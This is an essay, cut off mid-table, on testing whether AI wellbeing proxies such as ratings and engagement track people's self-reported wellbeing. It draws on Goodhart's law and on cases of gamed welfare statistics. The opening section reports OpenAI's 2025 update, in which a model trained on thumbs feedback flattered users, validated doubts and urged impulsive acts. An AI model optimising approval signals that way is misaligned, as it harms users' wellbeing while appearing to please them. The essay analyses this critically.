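# Checking AI welfare objectives against the wellbeing people report for themselves

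## What a proxy for wellbeing is and what people's own reports measure

A proxy for wellbeing is a measurable quantity that stands in for how well people's lives are going, which nobody can observe directly. Governments have long used income this way. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use ratings, time spent and predicted scores, and often train their systems to raise these numbers. This may or may not leave users better off. One way to investigate is to ask people about their own lives and compare their answers with the proxy.

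OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts that an update that month added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test (a comparison of product versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, but began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks that several changes together weakened the main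 reward signal, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the change in behaviour.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it aims to help users "thrive". But the measures it names for its A/B tests are thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences between two answers, and usage patterns, all of which concern the product. To find out whether users thrive, a developer has to decide what thriving consists of and then collect other data.

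### What wellbeing might be

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). They usually follow Parfit (1984), *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, in dividing theories of wellbeing into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division while granting that it is now standard. The division is still useful for anyone who relies on self-reports, because the three kinds of theory differ on how far a person's own report settles how well their life is going.

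On a hedonistic theory, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. People know their own experiences from the inside, so their reports of present feelings carry great authority. Their reports of remembered feelings carry less, and their judgments of their whole lives carry less still, because such a judgment is not a sum of pleasant moments. The choice of question also matters. Parfit cites Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On the variant that Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, Freud had the better of the two mental states because he preferred it, but his answer to a survey question about pain would have shown only the torment.

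Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Parfit finds it implausible that every desire counts, so he considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life. On this view, someone can sincerely report that their life is going well and be wrong. A person who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived, even if they never find out. An exile who wanted above all to be a good parent is worse off if his mistakes have ruined his children's lives, even though he will never hear about it.

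Another of Parfit's examples applies almost directly to software. He imagines a drug whose effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but which leaves the user with an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply never runs out. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, the drug would improve the user's life, a conclusion Parfit rejects. He prefers theories that count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, taken as a whole. The addict would globally prefer never to have started. Daily visits to an app reflect desires like the one for another dose, so learning users' global preferences requires asking them.

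Many social scientists use a closely related view, that wellbeing consists in judging one's own life favourably. A person's report has the most authority on this view. It can go wrong if the person is insincere, misreads the question, or picks a number that doesn't match their judgement, but in almost no other way.

Objective list theories say that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for goods include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his candidates for bads include being deceived or manipulated. On this view, a user whom an assistant has manipulated into contentment is badly off in at least one respect, which a high survey score would not reveal. Someone must write the list, and Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* who should do so and whether it is permissible to overrule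 people who want something else.

A tester can start work without settling this dispute, because under all of these theories a person's report is evidence of their wellbeing but not proof of it. But the choice of questionnaire already favors one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many researchers who measure happiness by self-report probably assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it.

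### Three kinds of direct report

A direct report is what a person says about their own life or feelings when asked. The most widely used guidance on collecting such reports comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) separates life evaluation, affect (feelings) and eudaimonia (roughly, the sense that one is living well and doing meaningful things). It advises measuring all three. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the exact questions.

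Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The question asks for a considered judgement, and the phrase "these days" is meant to keep people's mood at the moment from affecting their answer. The OECD recommends this question for surveys that have room for only one. It also asks survey bodies to publish the share of people who answer 4 or lower, since an average can hide them.

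To measure recent feelings, an interviewer asks people about feeling happy, worried, calm and sad yesterday, and they rate each feeling from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). Because anyone's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers 5,000. Its shortest module replaces them with a question about average pain over the past seven days, which doesn't distinguish physical from psychological pain.

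**Sense of purpose.** The interviewer asks how far the person feels that "the things you do in your life" are worthwhile. Answers again run from 0 to 10, and the person decides what counts as worthwhile.

A person's answers to these questions don't always rise and fall together. Someone nursing a dying parent may report a day full of worry and sadness and still give 9 for purpose. A hedonist would look first at the feelings, and a desire theorist at life satisfaction. The purpose question is closest to what many objective lists contain, though it still records the person's own view. An AI system could therefore raise one kind of report while lowering another, and a developer who collected only the first would count that as a success.

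### Why a product rating is something else

A product rating is what a person says about the system or its answer. It can be confused with a direct report because a person supplies both. The OECD does not count a person's stated income or trust in the government as subjective wellbeing, although surveys collect both. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up doesn't count either, because it is an opinion about something other than the person's life.

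Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a steady job, the assistant calls the plan brilliant, and the user clicks to rate the answer highly. The rating accurately records that the user liked the answer, but it is a mistake to read it as a sign that the user is better off. The user also gives it within seconds, long before the answer has had any consequences. And ratings come only from users who bother to click, whereas a survey can also reach people who never rate anything or who have stopped using the product.

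The word "satisfaction" further blurs the distinction between judging a product and judging one's own life. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A longer horizon guards against hasty clicks, but users asked after a year are still rating the product. A question such as "Has the assistant improved your life?" also asks for a verdict on the assistant, even though it mentions the person's life, and respondents have to guess how things would have gone without it. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI instead examined how emotional use of ChatGPT affects users' social and emotional wellbeing in a joint series of studies.

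### Construct validity, and a check between two imperfect measures

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Gabriel and colleagues apply the idea to AI assistants. They argue that wellbeing, on most definitions, can't be observed, so developers need proxies, and a good proxy is one that relates closely to wellbeing itself. The quantities that are easiest to measure often relate to it less closely. They give the example of money, which is fairly easy to count but often fails to translate into life satisfaction. They also cite a study of people towards the end of life, in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing, even though one might expect it to be a strong proxy at that stage.

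In that study the researchers judged the proxy by people's reports. But Gabriel and colleagues rightly count self-reported pleasure as a proxy too, since no instrument measures pleasure directly. Two people who feel the same may give different numbers, and groups may interpret the same question differently. The evidence that the numbers are still informative comes largely from what they predict. The OECD cites research in which job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce. Another OECD paper, on the revision of its guidelines, acknowledges that people use the scales differently but still concludes that the data are meaningful.

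A check of a proxy against direct reports therefore compares two imperfect measures, and a little algebra shows when the comparison is informative. Let *W* be a person's wellbeing, *P* the proxy and *R* the report, and suppose that

*P* = *aW* + *u* and *R* = *bW* + *v*,

where *a* and *b* say how strongly each measure responds to wellbeing, and *u* and *v* are errors unrelated to *W*. The covariance of the two measures, which is the extent to which they rise and fall together, is then

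Cov(*P*, *R*) = *ab* Var(*W*) + Cov(*u*, *v*).

The first term is the part a tester hopes to see, and the second is error that both measures share. If an app asks about life satisfaction straight after a pleasant chat, the user's good mood may raise both the thumbs-up rating and the life satisfaction score. The two will then agree for a reason that has little to do with how the user's life is going. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the two measures have different sources of error.

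A product rating is specific to the system and quick to collect, but it measures what people think of the product rather than how their lives are going, and once it is used as a reward, the system is trained to raise it. A life satisfaction score does measure how people think their lives are going, but it also responds to everything else that happens to them, so one assistant's contribution is hard to pick out. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists this attribution problem among the main obstacles to designing AI for wellbeing. When the two measures disagree, at least one of them is wrong about wellbeing, but the tester can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

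### The proxies in use

Van der Maden and colleagues also point out that wellbeing changes slowly, while developers optimise AI systems in fast cycles. This largely explains why developers use measures that update by the minute. Each of the main measures rests on a testable assumption.

| Proxy | What it consists of | What must hold for it to track wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Minutes, sessions, clicks, returns | People come back because the use does them good, and not from habit or compulsion |
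| Ratings | Thumbs, stars, choices between two answers | People like the answers that serve them |
| Predicted satisfaction | A model's forecast of the rating or survey answer a person would give | The forecast stays accurate for answers unlike those it learned from |
| Income or consumption estimates | What a household earns or spends, as recorded or as a model infers it | More money makes these particular people's lives better |
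| Scores from another model | A grade that a second model gives against written criteria | The criteria describe wellbeing, and the grader applies them as people would |

Predicted satisfaction is the easiest of these proxies to mistake for a direct report, especially when a model predicts life satisfaction on the usual 0 to 10 scale. The number is the model's prediction of how a person would rate their life, not a rating the person gave.

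In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The same post says that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. But returning is also a form of engagement, and a person can return every day because of addiction, as Parfit's addict does. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a New York Times investigation, which reports that OpenAI tuned the chatbot specifically to raise interaction. The post and the investigation may describe different periods.

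### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A proxy can have good construct validity when a developer adopts it and lose it later. Gabriel and colleagues warn that most wellbeing metrics rest on correlations, and that interventions based on correlations may fail when circumstances change. Training a system to raise the proxy is one change that could cause this failure.

Two social scientists made the general point in the 1970s. In a 1975 discussion of UK monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes in 1976, argued that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".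 Versions of Campbell's statement, now known as Campbell's law, go back to 1969, so it probably came before Goodhart's.

Most people quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities, drawing on a chapter that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

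The differences in wording matter to a tester. Goodhart predicts that a relationship between quantities, such as the correlation between thumbs-up clicks and life satisfaction, will tend to weaken under pressure. Campbell adds that the activity itself is damaged, so a chatbot trained on ratings may give worse advice as well as yield less informative ratings. Strathern's version is the most absolute of the three. Goodhart's "tend to" allows that some relationships survive the pressure, and a developer can measure whether the relationship holds for a particular proxy.

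## How welfare and development indicators were gamed once they became targets

Researchers have measured such distortions in several welfare and development indicators. They usually compare a figure on which money or careers depend with a second measure that the people reporting the figure do not control, and track the gap over time. The results mostly support Campbell's law, but the distortions range from a few per cent to about half of the reported progress. In English hospitals, a target also seems to have produced some of the improvement ministers wanted.

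### Payments per vaccinated child

GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began a scheme called immunisation services support in 2000. After two years of start-up money, the scheme paid governments US$20 for each additional child, above a baseline number, who had received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). The count came from each government's own administrative records. GAVI says its board chose these records because performance management requires timely data and because it wanted to strengthen national data systems rather than set up parallel ones. To qualify for the payments, countries had to show through an audit that their data were reliable.

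In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) re-estimated vaccination coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, using household surveys that asked mothers and other carers about children's vaccinations. The 51 countries that received GAVI's payments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, that would have justified payments of about $150 million, but GAVI had paid $290 million.

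Over-reporting varied widely between countries. A summary from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, where the research took place, lists six countries that overstated their increase fourfold, another ten that more than doubled it, 23 that overstated it by less than double, and eight that understated it. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, while survey-based coverage was closer to 50%.

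GAVI objected that surveys tend to give lower coverage, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering whether and how often their children were vaccinated. This is a reasonable objection to the survey-based level of coverage, but a weaker one to the survey-based increase. Suppose that the official counts were right and that carers always remembered the same share *r* of vaccinations. Then

survey-based increase = *r* × true increase,

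and *r* would have to be 7.4/13.9, or about 0.53. But worldwide survey-based coverage in 2006 was 74%, against an official 90%. Even if forgetting caused that whole difference, carers would have remembered about 82% of vaccinations. The comparison is rough, since the worldwide figures include many countries outside the scheme, but it suggests that steady forgetting explains only part of the shortfall. Lim and colleagues also used a regression that allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in a given year. The gap between official and survey-based coverage still widened significantly with GAVI's payments.

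GAVI's *Immunisation services support (ISS) update* gave a much lower figure for possible overpayments, $30 million to $40 million in eight countries, with most of it authorised for a single country. GAVI objected that Lim and colleagues had counted two countries that never received rewards, had mixed start-up grants with rewards, and had relied on modelled data with many missing values. The objection about start-up grants is valid, because GAVI did not base those grants on the number of children reported as immunised. But GAVI reached its own figure by comparing the official records with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF. Those estimates rely partly on the country reports under suspicion, so they will tend to reproduce some of the same errors.

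GAVI suspended further payments while a task team examined the methods, and noted that nobody had found misuse of funds. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins called the results "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary quoted in HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*.

### A vaccine without a reward, and schools paid per pupil

Comparing a figure that earns payment with a similar one that doesn't can help separate the effect of the payment from that of poor record-keeping. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014), which a Center for Global Development working group report draws on, examined African vaccination and school records. Clinics reported measles and DTP3 vaccinations through the same kind of system, but the scheme paid only for DTP3. After the payments began, official DTP3 coverage rose relative to survey-based coverage, while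 over-reporting of measles vaccination stayed constant. Forgetful carers and careless clerks should have affected the figures for both vaccines, so this comparison is stronger evidence that the payments inflated reporting than the DTP3 gap alone.

The average distortion was modest. In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the two researchers summarise it as a 5% overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. Payments are also not the only reason for inflated vaccination records. Other researchers compared official coverage with 71 national surveys for 2009 to 2013 and found that the official figures were much higher for both DTP3 and four other vaccines. The pattern was the same whether or not countries qualified for GAVI money. This result doesn't overturn that of Lim and colleagues, who examined an earlier period, but it suggests that a tester who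 finds a gap should measure how large it was before the reward existed.

Schools had a similar incentive after several African governments abolished primary school fees and began paying schools a central grant for each pupil. School officials supplied the enrolment figures, so they could bring in more money by reporting more children. Sandefur and Glassman compared these figures with household surveys and found that official enrolment exceeded survey-based enrolment by 2.4 percentage points before abolition, and that the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

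In Kenya, official enrolment grew substantially after the change, while household surveys showed little or no growth. Tanzania's official figures showed near-universal primary enrolment, but households reported that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was out of school. Across the African countries in the comparison, enrolment grew about a third more in official figures than in surveys, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. In 15 countries outside Africa, official enrolment was 0.8 percentage points lower than the household figure.

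The working group report acknowledges some innocent explanations. Official figures count children on a school's register, whereas some surveys count children who attended during a short period, so the two can differ when a child is ill or on two registers. Private schools often fail to report, which pushes official figures down. Most of these differences existed before the fees ended, so they can't easily explain a gap that widened afterwards. But free schooling may have led parents to register children who then rarely attended, and part of the 10 points would then be real registration rather than false reporting.

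Sandefur and Glassman distinguish two kinds of deception. In the vaccination scheme, governments misreported to a foreign donor, while in the school systems, schools misled their own governments, whose ministers may have believed the numbers. A developer can be in the position of the donor or the ministry, because the people who report a proxy's success may be misleading others or may have been misled by the data they receive.

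A mismatch alone does not establish gaming. In Cameroon, consumer prices rose by 3.1% a year from 1996 to 2001 according to official figures, and by 4.6% a year according to calculations from household surveys. The share of people in extreme poverty fell by 14 percentage points using the official prices, but by just under 10 using the survey prices. The working group report leaves open whether calculation mistakes, different methods or political pressure caused the difference. Nobody had linked a change in this gap to a change in the incentive, which Sandefur and Glassman did for the schools.

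### India's toilets

In October 2014 India began the Swachh Bharat Mission, a national sanitation campaign that promised to end open defecation by 2 October 2019. The reward for success was mainly political. All 599,963 villages declared themselves free of open defecation, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the result on the promised day. The Ministry of Jal Shakti told parliament that rural sanitation coverage had risen from 38.7% at the start to 100% at the end, based on figures the states supplied through an online system. In the same answer, it cited a survey from December 2018 in which 93.1% of rural households had access to a toilet.

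The declaration that rural India was free of open defecation was a claim about people's behaviour based on a count of toilets. The National Family Health Survey interviewed households about their behaviour between 2019 and 2021. K. S. James, who directed the institute that coordinated it, explained in The Wire's *Nearly one in five households in India practise open defecation*: "The survey asked about the use of toilets, not whether the infrastructure exists." Nineteen per cent of households used no toilet. In rural areas, about one household in four used none, according to The Hindu's *Over 25% rural households defecate in the open*.

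Even these figures are probably too low. The survey asked about whole households, so a family could count as toilet users even if some members defecated in the open. People may also have been reluctant to admit to a practice the government had campaigned against for five years. Researchers writing for Ideas for India adjusted for both problems and estimated that about half of rural people in their focus states, including Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan, defecated in the open.

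The survey's errors probably make the Indian evidence stronger, because embarrassed respondents would have made official figures look better than they were. The true gap is therefore likely to be at least as large as the measured one. In the vaccination case, by contrast, forgetful carers could have made official figures look worse than they were.

Open defecation did fall during the campaign period, from 39% of households in 2015–16 to 19%, according to a PTI report in Udayavani, *19% households do not use any toilet facility* (2022). But the gains fell far short of the claim. A later survey, reported in Scroll's *Over 21% rural households lack toilet access despite Modi's open defecation-free claim*, found that more than a fifth of rural households still had no access to a toilet. The available figures don't show how much of the gap came from toilets that were never built and how much from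 toilets that nobody used. A tester would need to know, because inspection would reveal missing toilets, but only questions about use would reveal unused ones.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, the Colombian government began to concentrate its social spending on poor households. Incomes are hard to verify, so its system, known as SISBEN, used a proxy. Interviewers recorded household characteristics, such as the state of the dwelling, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score. Households that scored below a fixed line could qualify for various welfare programmes.

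Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that the gaming changed as officials learned more. At first, some local politicians timed household interviews around local elections. Later, after local officials received the scoring formula, the distribution of scores broke sharply exactly at the eligibility line, with a surplus of households on the eligible side. An official who had the formula could work out which changes to a household's answers would bring its score under the line.

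The test for this needs no second survey. Real poverty varies gradually across a population, so the number of households should change smoothly from one score to the next. Let *n*(*s*) be the number of households at score *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the number that a smooth curve, fitted to scores well away from the line, would predict. The surplus just below the line is then

*B* = Σ [*n*(*s*) − *m*(*s*)],

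summed over the scores just below it. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 households at each score near the line, but 1,400 have the last eligible score and only 600 have the first ineligible one. About 400 households have probably moved across, and about 29% of those with the last eligible score do not belong there.

This calculation gives the size of the manipulation near the line but doesn't identify who was responsible. Officials could alter scores, and households could misdescribe their homes. Camacho and Conover's other results suggest that officials were responsible, because the break appeared around the time they were given the formula and was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The calculation would also miss a household whose score moved from far above the line to far below it, or lies spread evenly over all scores. Any score with a known formula and a cut-off can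 be gamed this way, including a benefit score from a machine-learning model.

### A ranking and a growth rate

The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The ranking measured business conditions rather than welfare, but it carried prestige and governments competed over their places in it.

The World Bank hired a law firm to investigate after staff reported irregularities internally in June 2020. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined improper changes to China's data in the 2018 edition and to Saudi Arabia's, the United Arab Emirates' and Azerbaijan's in the 2020 edition. China was heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition and ended up 78th. According to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*,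 staff first tried to add Hong Kong's data to China's scores, which would have changed what the ranking counted as China. When that and other attempts failed, they altered the data on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes.

The investigators concluded that senior leaders had pressured the Bank's economists. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation* reports that the leaders were trying to win China's support for increasing the Bank's funding. The investigators named Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, among those involved. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her role. The Bank's board released the investigation on 16 September 2021, and the Bank ended Doing Business the same day.

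An outsider comparing China's rank with other statistics would have had trouble spotting a seven-place change. Exposing it depended on people who knew how the data had been handled. The Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads of World Bank and IMF* recounts that Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, made accusations about the ranking in January 2018 and resigned twelve days later. The issue then went quiet until another whistleblower came forward in 2020. A log of every change to the data, recording who made it and why, would make detecting manipulation less dependent on whistleblowers.

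Economic growth is harder to audit this way, since a government that wants to exaggerate it usually controls the statistical office. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite records of light at night instead. Light tends to increase with real economic activity and is largely immune to manipulation (Becker Friedman Institute, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*). Governments of all kinds would like to overstate growth, but in strong democracies other institutions can stop them.

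A simplified version of the method assumes that true economic growth is *βl* in every country, where *l* is the growth in the country's night-time light. It also assumes that democracies report growth accurately and that autocracies multiply it by 1 + *θ*. Each unit of growth in light then adds *β* to reported growth in a democracy and (1 + *θ*)*β* in an autocracy. Dividing the second number by the first and subtracting 1 gives *θ*, the exaggeration. Martinez's estimate of *θ* is about 0.35, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would typically report about 5.4%.

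This calculation assumes that *β* is the same under both kinds of government, which may not be true. An autocracy might grow through industries that add little light, and this would look like exaggeration. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez reports that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the result. He also finds a larger gap when governments have more reason to exaggerate: in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops being eligible for foreign aid. A government that receives aid because its country is poor could lose that aid by making the country look richer, so it has more reason to exaggerate once eligibility ends. Ordinary differences between economies would be unlikely to widen the gap at these particular times.

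The 35% is an average over many countries and years, so it cannot be used to correct one country's figure for one year. Light also works as a check partly because governments are not paid for it. If donors began to reward brightness, a ministry could increase it by putting up street lamps.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave each public health care organisation a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" because managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and losing their jobs. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

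Bevan and Hood compare the system with Soviet planning, where managers learned to keep their results modest because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Planners call this a ratchet effect. A single national target avoids it but gives organisations that already exceed the target a reason to slip back towards it. Managers can also neglect whatever the target leaves out. Bevan and Hood give the example of English general practice, where doctors had to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that in many places patients could no longer book more than 48 hours ahead. This restriction helped practices meet the target but did not help patients who wanted an appointment the following week.

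Hospital waits nevertheless fell. Carol Propper and Matt Sutton compared England with Scotland, which had no such policy, and the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* summarises what they found. Their comparison removes any change that the two countries shared:

effect = (change in English waits) − (change in Scottish waits).

Waits for planned care fell in England relative to Scotland. Shorter waits, which the policy did not focus on, fell too, so hospitals do not seem to have met the target simply by making other patients wait longer. Researchers who compared England with Wales, where hospitals that missed their targets expected extra money instead of punishment, also found that the English policy reduced waits.

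Later evidence complicates this success. Marques and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), studied English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waiting times fell drastically in those years, but patients' total time waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the official list. The same blog describes a cruder method at a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, where some managers kept a separate waiting list out of the official records.

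Propper and Sutton's result and that of Marques and colleagues can both be right. The first covers the early years of the policy, when the worst waits lasted well over a year and hospitals had much to gain from treating people sooner. By 2006 the permitted wait was far shorter, and further cuts may have been easier to achieve in the records than in practice. But if the early figures also left out the work-up period, the comparison with Scotland could have missed some waiting that had shifted into that period. A tester should therefore measure the whole wait, starting when the patient first seeks hospital care.

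The English evidence rules out the strongest reading of Strathern's sentence, that a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target. But Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, the centre can't tell whether all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has manipulated the data. The reported figure is the same in all four cases, so the centre needs other evidence to distinguish them.

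### Kinds of gaming and the checks that expose them

In the vaccination, school and sanitation cases, researchers compared the official figure with people's answers to factual questions in household surveys. Nobody asked how satisfied they were with their lives, so these comparisons test whether a service reached people but not how much better off it made them. The other checks did not rely on people's own accounts. Camacho and Conover used the statistical distribution of scores, Martinez used satellite measurements, and the World Bank's investigators examined internal conduct and records. For English waiting times, researchers used hospital records and comparisons with other countries.

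Some cases belong in more than one row of the table, because people under pressure to improve a number may try several methods.

| Kind of gaming | Cases | Check that exposes it | Evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reporting | DTP3 vaccinations; African school enrolment; growth in autocracies; altered Doing Business data; the Phoenix waiting list | An independent survey or physical trace, followed from before the reward began; a similar figure that earns no reward; an audit of who changed the data | Household answers for vaccinations and schools; satellite light for growth; internal reports and investigation for Doing Business |
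| Manipulation at a threshold | Colombia's SISBEN score | A count of cases on each side of the line, before and after people learn the formula | Statistical distribution of scores |
| Effort moved to what is counted | Toilets built in India; appointments within 48 hours in England | Questions about use or results; measurement of work outside the target | Household answers about toilet use; a patient's complaint about appointments |
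| Changed definitions | Time before joining the English waiting list; the attempt to count Hong Kong in China's score; "open defecation free" judged by toilets built | Recalculation under a fixed definition that covers the whole outcome | Fuller hospital records for waits; the investigation for Doing Business; household answers for India |

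## Why optimising a proxy can pull it away from wellbeing

A proxy can diverge from wellbeing when people who stand to gain from a higher number find ways to raise it, as in the cases of gaming. It can also diverge when everyone involved is honest, because choosing whatever scores highest changes what a high score means. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, but a tester has to look for each in a different place.

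### Picking the best score also picks lucky errors

Regressional Goodhart arises because every imperfect proxy contains error. When a developer picks the option with the highest score, that score is usually high partly because the option is good and partly because the error happened to favour it.

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an assistant and wants the one that most improves users' lives. Let *W* be a version's effect on wellbeing, with mean 0 and SD 1, and let the proxy be

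*P* = *W* + *u*,

where *u* is an error unrelated to *W*, and both follow normal distributions. For *P* and *W* to correlate at 0.7, the variance of *u* must be 1/0.7² − 1, or about 1.04, which gives *P* an SD of about 1.43. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 SDs above the mean. The version with the best proxy score therefore has

expected proxy value = 2.51 × 1.43 ≈ 3.6,

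expected wellbeing = 2.51 × 0.7 ≈ 1.8.

The developer has still gained, since a version picked at random would have an expected wellbeing of 0, but treating the 3.6 as the benefit to users overstates it by a factor of two. Testing more versions raises both numbers and widens the gap. With 10,000 versions, the winner's expected proxy value is about 5.5 and its expected wellbeing about 2.7. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism unavoidable for any inexact measure. Measuring the winner again would, on average, remove the overstatement, because the new measurement's errors played no part in choosing the winner.

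Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study selection that keeps only the options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold *m*. They distinguish four outcomes as *m* grows and selection becomes stricter.

| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
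| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error are both normal, the outcome is benign. For a large *m*, the expected goal among the selected options is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. In the example of the 100 versions, *c* is 0 and the fraction is 1/2.04, or 0.49, which is why about half of the winning score was real. (The lemma assumes that *a* is greater than *b*, and the example narrowly breaks this condition, but for independent normal variables the factor of 0.49 holds anyway.)

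The correlation between proxy and wellbeing is 0.7 across all versions, but only about 0.3 among those that score above 3.6. A tester who examined only these top scorers might conclude that the proxy was nearly useless, even though selecting on it had raised wellbeing a good deal.

This result depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors are rarely huge. Heavy-tailed errors are usually modest too, but occasionally one is enormous, as when a model that predicts life satisfaction gives an absurdly high score to an unfamiliar kind of conversation. If such errors are independent of wellbeing, an extreme score is almost certainly the result of an extreme error. With enough versions to choose from, the highest-scoring one then has an enormous error and roughly average wellbeing, and the gain of 1.8 disappears. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise earlier research that classes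 this as weak Goodhart.

Their own example is worse. They let the goal follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, and they make large errors more likely where the goal is low. The expected goal among the selected options then shrinks like

(*η*/*m*)^(*b* − 1),

where *η* is the smallest possible error and *b* now sets how thin the tail of the error is. With *η* = 1 and *b* = 3, the average is 1 before selection and about 0.0025 among options that score above 20. This is strong Goodhart, and it depends on the link that the researchers built in between large errors and low values of the goal. Welfare data could contain a similar link. If the loneliest users of a companion app log by far the longest sessions, a developer who selects for extreme minutes selects for loneliness. The tester should therefore look at the reports of the people with the most extreme proxy values,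 whom an overall correlation largely hides.

### When the relationship bends outside the tested range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves people into conditions unlike those in which the developer observed the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the developer's model is too simple, so it is roughly right within the observed range but wrong outside it. In the other, the relationship between the proxy and wellbeing changes at some boundary. Hours of sleep might relate to wellbeing in this way. An extra hour helps a tired person, but somebody who sleeps fourteen hours a day may be ill.

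A small example shows how too simple a model can pass a careful check. Suppose a person has two free hours each evening and spends *x* of them with an entertaining assistant and *y* with friends, so that *x* + *y* = 2. Their wellbeing is

*W* = ln *x* + ln *y*,

which means that both activities are good and that each extra minute of either adds less than the last. The proxy is *x* alone, the time spent with the assistant.

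| Hours with the assistant (*x*) | Hours with friends (*y*) | Wellbeing (*W*) |
|---|---|---|
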